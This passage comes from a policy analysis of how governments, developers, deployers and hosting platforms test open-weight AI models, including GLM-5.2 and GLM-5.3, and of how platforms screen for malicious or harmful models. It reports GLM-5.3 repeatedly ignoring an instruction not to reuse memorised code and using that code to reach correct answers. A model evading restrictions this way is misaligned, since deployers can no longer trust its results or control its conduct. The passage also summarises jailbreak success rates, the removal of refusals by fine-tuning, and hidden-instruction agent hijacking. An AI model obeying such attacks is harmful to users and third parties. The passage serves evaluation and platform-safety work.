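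By mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models have gone through the process, or whether any developer changed a model because of it. Any results the government shares go to developers and perhaps to trusted partners, but not to adapters or hosting platforms.

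Critics also doubt that the process is voluntary. In June, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as proof that the order created an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar argument about the finished framework. The June cases show that the government can pressure a developer without any formal power to license, but they are weaker evidence about the framework, which the agencies were still writing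 at the time.

CAISI, which does much of the government's public testing, is also small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to an Associated Press story in Independent en Español, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI, now called CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead officials to alter or suppress findings. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, but it did publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September.

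### How governments test open-weight models

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 shows what a government tester can do without a developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of the program and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles, and PortBench is the private software benchmark mentioned above. For the closed US models, CAISI turned off the separate filters during these tests so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

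| Benchmark (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. A later open-weight model, Kimi K3, soon surpassed it, scoring 32% in CAISI's testing.

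CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safeguards. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, so it helped with much the same work when the request looked technical. A tester who had used only the openly malicious requests would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

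The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's hacking ability using its own tests. AISI found the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on tasks that each require a single cyber skill. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. CAISI had also compared it to Opus 4.6 using largely different tasks, which makes both results more convincing.

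AISI also found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays about the same, a pre-release test of a closed model also gives about half a year's warning of the capabilities anyone will be able to download.

The institute depends on others for access to closed models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers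 not share models*. Both countries' systems are voluntary. The British system has more money, and the institute has published more about how it makes its comparisons than the US government has about its new framework, but a request from Washington was apparently enough to keep the institute from getting one of the year's most important models.

### Why a derivative needs its own test

All these results describe the model as its developer released it. CAISI says that it did not test versions with the built-in safeguards removed, and that its safeguard results show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

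In their study of GLM-5.3, Anthropic's staff altered the model to weaken its refusals, then tested it on standard sets of harmful requests. The altered model refused about 3% of the requests in one set, 2% in another and 12% in a third, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. It did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and scored only a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests. The work used about $4,400 of computing time.

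The developer's capability results for GLM-5.3 still roughly described the altered model, but the safeguard results had become almost useless. Adapters can therefore often start from the parent model's capability results, unless the new training was meant to add skills, but they should rerun the safeguard tests. Safeguard tests are usually much quicker, since judging a refusal takes one reply, whereas a capability test that involves attacking a simulated network can take hours.

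Anthropic's experiment measured deliberate removal, so it doesn't show how much an adapter who tunes a model on legal contracts might damage its refusals by accident. To find out, the adapter would need to send the same requests to the parent and derivative models under the same settings. Including both harmful and harmless requests would show whether the derivative now refuses too little or too much. With 100 harmful requests, a measured refusal rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the adapter could easily miss a small decline. With 1,000 requests, the margin falls to about 2 points.

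Compression can also change a model. CAISI ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, in science and mathematics, to check that neither the compression nor its own set-up had significantly harmed performance. Few adapters will do as much, but comparing a model's score with a known result is an easy way to find out that something has gone wrong.

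In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the 3 million models that Huang reported for the platform two months later. The count relies on uploaders' labels, so it misses models whose uploaders didn't disclose the removal and probably includes some whose safeguards still partly work. It also gives little indication of how many people use these models.

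Some of these adapters test their models, but to show that the safeguards are gone. One uploader claims that an altered GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The makers of another derivative claim to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face removed one GLM-5.3 derivative in October but left others up. The developer of a tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that an altered model is just an "answering machine" and that its users need not have bad intentions. Many don't, and security researchers have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Those reasons matter when deciding who should have such a model, but the original developer's safeguard results still don't apply to it.

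### Anthropic's study of a competitor's model

The rest of Anthropic's study examined GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the earlier GLM-5.2 never did.

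Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly. In one session, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

Fasano and colleagues then tried to get around the model's safeguards. A false story about a security exercise worked 64% of the time, and a technique that interfered with the model's reasoning worked 92% of the time. The altered model complied every time. They report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", though they add that its abilities could also help defenders.

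Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it was considering a stock market listing, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* pointed out. Its staff also chose the competitor, the tests and the comparisons.

The findings on capability hold up well despite this. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks and that it completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. Anyone with enough computing power can also download the model and repeat the public tests, so Anthropic's lack of independence matters less here.

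The exact gap with Mythos Preview is less certain, because the differences of 50 against 56 successes in 410 attempts and 4 against 6 in 100 could easily be due to chance. Memorisation may also have helped. In a separate test that used open-source code, Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Irregular had seen the same in closed models, so memorisation doesn't necessarily favour either side, but it makes benchmarks built on public code harder to interpret.

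Fasano and colleagues report that attackers can get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the 100% comes from the altered model, and ITmedia warns against taking it as the original's failure rate. The original refuses plainly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, according to Tom's Hardware. Yet it refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, which is similar to what CAISI found with GLM-5.2. The safeguards seem weak against anyone who avoids stating a harmful purpose.

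The comparison with Claude is the least fair part. Z.ai and other outsiders cannot alter Claude's weights as Anthropic altered GLM-5.3's, so part of the difference comes from how the two companies release their models and would remain even if Z.ai's safety training were excellent. Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, which is more than many would-be attackers have, though a well-funded group could manage it.

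On balance, the study is good evidence about what GLM-5.3 can do but weaker evidence that Z.ai was unusually careless. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find each other's faults, so platforms and regulators should not ignore their findings, but they should not let a competitor decide which faults matter either.

### What only the deployer can test

A deployer knows which systems and data the finished product will be able to access. An open-weight model might be harmless as a writing assistant but dangerous once a company connects it to payroll. Parties that handle the model earlier cannot test that connection because it does not exist yet.

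CAISI's tests of agent hijacking show the limits of a general test. CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, hid malicious instructions in that material, and checked whether the model carried them out. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. Automated attacks designed for the model were more successful, although they took longer to work than they did against the other open-weight models CAISI tested. A company can reasonably use these results to choose between models. But if its own product reads invoices and can make payments, the company also needs to hide instructions in test invoices and check whether the product makes a payment as a result.

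Deployers also need to check that the model follows their rules. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did and used the code to reach correct answers. The model would have passed a test that scored only its answers. Irregular advises companies to measure how reliably a model follows such restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy, and to check its reasoning and actions as well as its results. The deployer of a customer service product could run a similar test by forbidding the model to open other customers' records and then giving it tasks that would be easier if it did.

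A company that runs an open-weight model itself has to add and test any filters that the developer would have run on a hosted version. If it rents the model from a cloud provider, the provider may have added filters or changed settings. CAISI did not test any rented versions of GLM-5.2 and warns that their results could differ from its own, especially for security and safeguards. One advantage of running the model in-house is that it stays the same until the company replaces it, so earlier test results still apply.

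Deployers have little reason to publish their test results, many of which would mean little outside their own product. But some would help others. For example, if a deployer finds that a model keeps ignoring a certain kind of restriction, other deployers would want to know, and the developer could fix the problem in the next version.

### Failures between components

Even a careful deployer can miss a fault if it tests each part of a product separately. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives the example of a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. A worker types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the worker's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service reads all this, classifies it as a crisis and triggers an intervention plan. An open-weight model then writes a reply based on the plan, and the company receives a formal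 report on a worker who was only briefly stressed.

Each part may have worked as its maker intended. Suppose the maker of the outside service tests it on single messages and finds that it wrongly reports a crisis for 1% of ordinary ones. That figure is correct, but this product never sends a message on its own. With the late-night messages attached, the rate rises to 10%. If staff send 2,000 ordinary messages a month, the company gets 200 false crisis reports instead of the 20 it expected.

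Testing the language model more thoroughly would not have helped, because the error occurred before the model wrote anything. Publishing its weights would not help much either, since an auditor could examine the model in detail and still know nothing about the database or the outside service, which other parties may control.

The deployer can find the problem by running realistic conversations through the whole product, but this often doesn't reveal the cause. To find the cause, the deployer can rerun the failed conversations, switching off or replacing one component at a time. Testing every combination is impractical, because three components that can each be on or off give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. It makes more sense to start from a failure and work backwards, which requires the deployer to record what each component received and passed on.

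AI agents make this harder because they may choose their tools while they work. Two identical requests can then pass through different combinations of components, including combinations the deployer has never tested. Deployers of these products need to repeat each test several times, restrict which tools the agent can choose, and keep testing after launch.

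## Screening models on hosting platforms

A hosting platform can check a model before anyone else downloads it. The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What the platform does | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File scan | Searches the files for code that would run on the user's computer | Malware | Anything harmful in the model's outputs |
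| Keywords | Searches names, tags and model cards | Purposes that uploaders state openly | Vague or coded descriptions |
| Declared lineage | Looks up the parent model that the uploader named | Derivatives of known problem models | Parents that the uploader left out |
| Sample outputs | Examines the uploader's examples, or makes a few of its own | An obvious speciality | Abilities that the samples don't show |
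| Behavioural test | Runs the model on many requests and scores the results | What the model does when asked | Requests that nobody thought to include |

Keyword searches work surprisingly well because many uploaders don't hide what they are doing. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) used only metadata to identify almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, mostly on Civitai and the rest on Hugging Face. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women. Keyword searches can miss models with innocuous file names, such as a video model of a young actress described in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. That model was in a directory full of models clearly intended for pornography, so a search that covers an uploader's other files would catch cases like this.

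Checking declared lineage is also easy, because uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used these tags to find 419 models fine-tuned from ones already flagged as security risks. A platform could check the tags at upload and send any derivative of a known undressing model to a reviewer. But an uploader who wants to avoid review can leave the tag out.

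Sampling a model's outputs and testing its behaviour require more resources because the platform has to load the model on suitable hardware, write prompts and judge the results. An image classifier can check the example pictures on a model's page without running the model, but the uploader chose those pictures.

### How outside firms scan files for malicious code

Platforms already share one kind of analysis, scanning files for malicious code, with outsiders on a large scale. Much of the danger comes from pickle, a file format that stores a model as a set of instructions for rebuilding it in Python. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, these instructions can run any code. An attacker can add a command that gives them control of the computer of anyone who loads the model.

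Newer formats such as Safetensors avoid this by storing data without instructions, but pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Some came from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

Hugging Face uses several scanners, most of them from other companies:

- Cisco provides an updated version of the antivirus engine ClamAV, which checks every public file.
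- PickleScan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft according to JFrog, looks for suspicious functions in pickle files.
- Guardian, from the security firm Protect AI, covers pickle and other formats, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that it also draws on reports from bounty hunters.
- JFrog, another security firm, provides a scanner that analyses any code it finds, since code inside a model file is often harmless.

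Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the antivirus scan runs every time an uploader changes a repository. Each file gets a badge, and one unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository. A missing badge may mean that the scan is pending or has failed. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that when scanners disagree, the site shows the most severe label, which adds to the false alarms.

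The security firms have something to gain from this. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* says that Guardian customers can have threats blocked automatically, while visitors to Hugging Face get only the warning. Scanning a large public catalogue presumably also helps a firm improve its product. Hugging Face invites other firms to join, and it already does more than some competitors. Digregorio and colleagues found that Kaggle, another large platform, did not publicly document any malware scanning of user-contributed models.

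### How many files the scanners flag, and how often they are wrong

Protect AI had run 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, according to Nguyen and colleagues. As of January 2026, its database listed 16,977 flagged models, less than 1% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face. Some of the flagged models contain risky features but are not deliberate attacks.

Warnings are far more common among pickle files. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's own results for 8,859 such files in popular repositories. The site labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 (about a third) "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". A "caution" label gives users little help in deciding what to do. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 706 harmless models, it flagged 177 of them (25%).

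Scanners also miss real attacks. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs a model, records what it does to the operating system, and compares this with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Ali and Case applied it to 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in six weeks of spring 2026, found 41 malicious ones, and then ran existing scanners on the same 41.

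| Scanner | Share of the 41 detected |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% |
| PickleScan | 56% |
| Fickling | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 93% |

One of the 41 would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It went undetected for three days after upload and had 108 downloads by the time ModelShield found it.

These percentages probably favor ModelShield a little, because the comparison includes only attacks that it caught. ModelShield would miss malicious code that stays dormant during the test, which is why Ali and Case recommend using it alongside scanners that read the file. The four scanners don't include the commercial products from Protect AI and JFrog, so Hugging Face's combined system may do better than any row of the table.

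Running each model takes less computing time than one might expect. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finished 90% of them within 35.5 seconds each. At the median speed, one machine would need about 14 months to check 3 million models, so a hundred machines could do it in perhaps a week. False alarms may also be fixable. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, analyses how a pickle file uses each function instead of just looking up the function's name. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, although scanners tend to perform better on benchmarks built by their own developers than elsewhere.

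Some of the best data on disagreement between scanners come from ClawHub, a registry of "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to AI agents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and all three flagged 0.69% of the whole registry. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%.

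This doesn't mean that most of the flags were wrong, because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which is good at recognising known malware, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry finally judged malicious. But a registry cannot settle disagreements by counting how many scanners flagged a skill. Scanners of model files may well disagree less, because skills contain instructions in ordinary language, which are harder to classify than code.

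Many developers seem to ignore the warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found that 22.1% of the flagged models appeared in at least one public software project. One, a small text-sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. The researchers found no sign in the code patterns they studied that developers had checked a model's origin or cleaned it before use. Some of these flags may be false alarms, and some developers may have added the model before anyone flagged it.

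A label that wrongly reassures users can be worse than a warning they ignore. Digregorio and colleagues found that a file was still labeled "Safe" when none of the scanners supported its format. A platform that shares analysis with outsiders needs separate labels for files that nobody has checked and files that someone checked without finding a problem.

### Why this arrangement does not carry over to harmful behaviour

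Malware scanning works as a shared task, despite its errors, because everyone involved wants roughly the same thing. People who download a model do not want it to take over their computer, so a warning is useful even if the platform leaves the file up. What counts as malware also varies little between users, so one scan can serve them all.

The person who downloads a model for undressing people in photographs often intends the harm. A badge reading "can make nude pictures from a photograph" would not deter them and might help them choose a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin of the non-profit AI Forensics, in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), found pages on Hugging Face that already compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. A platform therefore has to be ready to restrict or remove such a model, which requires much better evidence than a warning label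 does.

The evidence is also harder to get. Malicious code is in the file, even if disguised, but a person's consent is not. A language model's refusals can depend on the wording of the request.

This work also has no obvious business model. Security firms sell protection to companies that use models, not to the women depicted in fake nude pictures. The work can also harm the people who do it. Qiwei (2026) cautions that researchers should study this kind of abuse only with safeguards for themselves and the people depicted, and in partnership with experts in preventing sexual violence. A security firm therefore cannot simply add this screening to an existing scanner.

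### The AI Forensics study

Bouchaud and Semenzin ran three tests on Hugging Face in summer 2026. They focused on Spaces, the platform's roughly 1.5 million browser apps.

They first tested whether the popular tools could undress people. They took the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant on 25 June, gave each one an AI-generated picture, and asked for the same pose and face but topless. They used no tricks to get around safeguards, and seven of the nine models complied.

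They then looked for safeguards in the Spaces themselves. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had the language model GLM-5.2 read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their outputs, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The sample came to nearly 500 Spaces, according to Senator Margaret Hassan's letter to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

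Finally, they measured demand by setting up decoy image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week the decoys received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another language model sorted them, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand. The model classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

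The test of nine models is the most convincing part because it is simple, anyone can repeat it, and the result is hard to misread. Nine models are too few to show how common the problem is across the platform, but they are the ones a visitor would probably find first.

The 3% figure does not show how many Spaces are dangerous. GLM-5.2 had access only to what each Space's author had written, so it could have missed a filter on an outside service that the Space calls. Some of the Spaces may also be unable to make a nude picture, in which case the missing filter does little harm.

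Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% figure a lower bound because they never advertised the decoys as sexual, but there are reasons to doubt their argument.

The decoys always failed, so one person may have rephrased the same request several times. The researchers logged no accounts or addresses, for privacy reasons, so they cannot tell how many people sent the 1,081 submissions. People refused by mainstream image editors may also be more likely to try an unfamiliar Space. The result is good evidence that an unmonitored image editor on Hugging Face will attract a lot of abuse, but the share of abusive requests could be higher or lower elsewhere on the site.

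### Hugging Face's reply, and whether it could test Spaces automatically

Hugging Face told the news agency AFP that it took the report seriously and would act where the study had revealed gaps, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). But it called claims of a systemic lack of moderation inaccurate. It also said the study's methods produced significant false positives and gave a distorted picture of the platform as a whole.

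The complaint about false positives is reasonable for the review of source code, and possibly for the sorting of requests, since the report gives no error rate for either. It is much weaker for the test of nine models, because the researchers looked at the pictures themselves. Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent, so the dispute is over enforcement. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

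Hassan's letter also cites a report that Hugging Face considers it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Each Space runs whatever code its author wrote, so there is no single place to put a filter. Bouchaud and Faddoul, in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, answered in August with a way to test Spaces from outside. ("NCII" stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) Their method has three steps:

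1. A program sends a picture of a person to the Space and asks it to undress them.
2. Face-matching software checks whether the face in the result is still the same person's.
3. A nudity detector checks whether the result is sexual.

The program flags the Space only if the face matches and the picture is sexual, so a tool that makes erotic pictures of invented people would pass. This removes one likely source of false positives. Bouchaud and Faddoul ran such a system and found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures. They calculate that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests to almost any app built with it.

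Both sides may be right, because testing a Space now and then is not the same as filtering every request it receives. A Space's creator could also change it after it passes, so the platform would have to repeat the test. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge other limits of the method. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a nudity detector will miss degrading pictures of people who are clothed. The method also can't catch a tool that makes pictures of celebrities from their names alone, since there is no original face to compare. Still, a platform could run this behavioural test cheaply on its most popular image editors, and outsiders have already built a version of it.

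### Civitai's simpler rule

Civitai has made screening easier by banning all models of real people, instead of reviewing images from them as it used to. It did so under pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025.

If a model is named after an actress, a reviewer on Hugging Face has to work out whether it is for sexual content and whether she consented, while a reviewer on Civitai only has to establish that she is a real person. Keyword searches and image classifiers suit Civitai's rule much better because they can recognise a famous name or face but cannot determine whether she consented. They are less useful for private individuals, whose names and faces are not on any list.

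The ban also rules out harmless models, such as those people make of their own faces. It moved part of the problem to Hugging Face, where users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models.

### What the review would cost

Even a fairly accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when harmful models are rare. Suppose that 0.1% (3,000) of Hugging Face's 3 million models are harmful, and that an automated screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The screen would flag 2,700 harmful models and 59,940 harmless ones, or 62,640 in total, so about 4% of the flags would be correct. If a person spent two hours on each flagged model, the review would take 125,280 hours, or about 70 staff-years of 1,800 hours.

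These inputs are illustrative, and the real ones could be worse. The 5,000 models that moved from Civitai would alone make up 0.17% of the catalogue if they were all still there. A 2% false alarm rate is also optimistic for judging harm, given that PickleScan wrongly flagged 25% of harmless models at the easier task of detecting malicious code.

The 70 staff-years would cover one screening of the existing catalogue. Hugging Face has added an average of about 900,000 models a year since August 2023, and screening those at the same rates would take another 21 staff-years each year.

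Improving triage, the choice of which models get a full review, would change the total far more than hiring would. The table compares three options against reviewing every flag.

| Approach | Full reviews | Harmful models found | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 62,640 | 2,700 | 70 |
| Cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% | 8,694 | 2,700 | 10 |
| Take a ten-minute first look at every flag | 8,559 | 2,565 | 15 |
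| Screen only the 100,000 riskiest models | 3,760 | 1,800 | 4 |

The ten-minute look assumes that a reviewer can dismiss 90% of the false alarms in that time while wrongly dismissing 5% of the harmful models. The last row assumes that the platform can use keywords and declared lineage to pick out 100,000 models that include 2,000 of the 3,000 harmful ones. Nearly half of the flagged models would then be harmful, but the screen would not cover the other 1,000 harmful models, and the platform would have to rely on complaints to find them.

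Platforms could also review the most downloaded models first. That makes sense for malware, where each download puts another computer at risk. It works less well for sexual images, because a model of a private person may do them great harm with only five downloads. Few of the requests to AI Forensics' decoys involved public figures, so reviewing models in order of downloads could leave those depicting most victims until last.

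Outside reviewers reduce the total hours only if they work faster than the platform's staff. A specialist who needs 30 minutes instead of two hours would cut the original 70 staff-years to about 17. Otherwise, outsiders only take over part of the work, and how much of their time goes to harmless models depends on whether the platform screens the flags first. If it forwards every flag, 96% of the models they review will be harmless. If its own staff first give each flagged model the ten-minute look, which takes about 6 staff-years in total, the outsiders receive 8,559 cases, 70% of them harmless, and need about 9.5 staff-years to review them.

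## Reports from outside researchers and the evidence they must supply

Even a platform that screens its catalogue well will learn about some harmful models only through complaints. Gorwa and Veale want platforms to draw on more outside help, but they do not say when a platform should accept an outsider's claims. Complaints are often about what a model would do if given certain instructions, and the platform may have no quick way to verify them.

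### When a host counts as knowing

In the EU, a company that stores other people's files is not liable for an illegal file unless it knows about it and fails to remove it quickly. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* describes this as a conditional exemption and contrasts it with Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects hosts from most claims even if they know about the content. The EU first adopted the rule in its E-Commerce Directive and restated it in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online intermediaries.

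The host's knowledge has to be specific, so a general suspicion that some models on the site are illegal does not count. According to Gorwa and Veale, an outsider's notice suffices if it is precise enough for a "diligent economic operator" to identify the illegal content, assess it and act. The aim is for hosts to remove manifestly illegal content without having to examine every upload in legal or factual detail.

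This works well for a pirated film, but reports about a model can be harder to check. Suppose a novelist reports that a language model, when given the opening lines of her book, continues it word for word in 7 of 20 attempts. To confirm this, the host has to load the model, run the prompts and compare the results with the book. Gorwa and Veale think that evidence that takes scientific analysis to verify would probably not meet the threshold on social media. It may, however, be the only evidence available on a platform that hosts models.

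The DSA leaves some room for technical claims. Under Article 16, a notice gives a host knowledge of a particular item if a diligent host could identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The novelist could argue that running 20 prompts is not a legal examination. The host could reply that the courts have ruled out detailed factual examinations too. It is unclear which argument would win.

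The rule may also reward hosts for lacking expertise. A host can plausibly claim that it learned nothing definite from a notice if it employs nobody who understands such evidence, but not if it has a good testing team. The word "diligent" limits this advantage, since a court can ask what a careful host could have done. Gorwa and Veale question whether courts should expect as much from small platforms as from rich social networks.

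For some offences, legality depends on what a model can do. UK law on indecent images of children covers data "capable of conversion" into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that a generative model could sometimes meet that description. Someone relying on that law would need to prove what the model can do, and the model card may not include that information.

Reporters can often make their case more easily by complaining about the model's page, because its title, description and sample pictures are ordinary content that a moderator can judge by looking. They can also cite the platform's own rules, such as Civitai's ban on models of real people, which the platform may enforce without proof that anyone broke the law.

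### A draft evidence pack

Gorwa and Veale propose templates for complaints, which they call evidence packs. They suggest that a pack could cover either a model's potential for harm or its misuse elsewhere, but they do not draft one. The sample pack below uses an invented case in which a researcher suspects that someone tuned a "writing assistant" to produce scam messages that appear to come from banks.

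| Field | What the reporter supplies | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Repository, revision, digital fingerprint of the files, and any compression | Revision of 3 November, uncompressed |
| Test method | Software, settings, any system prompt, and how the reporter judged the outputs | Default settings, no system prompt, two people judging each reply separately |
| Prompts | The full text, or a sample with the rest shared in confidence, and the number tried | Ten tried, two in the report and eight sent privately |
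| Success rate | Successes out of all attempts | 46 of 50, with each prompt run five times |
| Comparison with the base model | The same test on the parent | 5 of 50 |
| Off-platform misuse | Dated examples, and the reason for linking them to this model | Two scam messages that share odd phrases with the model's replies |
| Rule breached | The law and country, or the clause of the platform's policy | The platform's ban on tools for fraud |

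The version matters because an uploader can replace the files after hearing of a complaint. Without a fingerprint, the platform might test the new files and conclude that the reporter was wrong.

Prompts are the hardest part of a report to share. Publishing a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards helps abusers as well as the platform, but nobody can check a prompt they have not seen. Sharing it privately with the platform is usually the best compromise. The reporter can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, which does not reveal the text but lets anyone who sees it later confirm that it has not been changed. Secrecy matters much less if the model's safeguards are gone entirely, because ordinary requests will work.

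The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence, even if it is genuine.

Comparing the tuned model with the base model helps show who should be told about the problem. In the table, the tuned model's 46 successes against the base model's 5 are strong evidence that the tuning changed the model's behaviour. If the base model had produced scam messages in 44 of the 50 attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. The complaint would then be about the base model, and removing this one derivative would achieve little.

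The off-platform evidence is the weakest part of the invented case. Nothing in the scam messages identifies the model that wrote them, and the shared phrases could also be there because whoever adapted the model trained it on scam messages already in circulation. A post in which a scammer names the model and explains how to use it would be much stronger evidence.

A good pack makes a claim much easier to check than it was to discover. The platform could write ten new prompts of the same kind and run each once. If the reporter's figure is right and the attempts are independent, there is a more than 99% chance that at least seven of the ten would succeed. If the derivative behaved like its base model, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000. This check would not settle every dispute, but one moderator with access to a suitable machine could do what would otherwise be close to a research project.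 That also makes it harder for a host to say that a diligent operator could not have known.

Few people outside a research group could fill in the whole form. A woman who finds a model of herself should not have to run 50 trials and test the parent model before anyone will read her complaint. Platforms should therefore decide faster when the form is complete, but start investigating even if they receive only a short report. The platform or an outside tester can supply the missing evidence.

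### How the evidence changes with the complaint

Gorwa and Veale suggest different packs for different complaints. For example, if courts decide that a trained model can itself breach copyright or data protection law, the pack for those complaints should list the tests that would reveal a breach. The packs might differ as follows.

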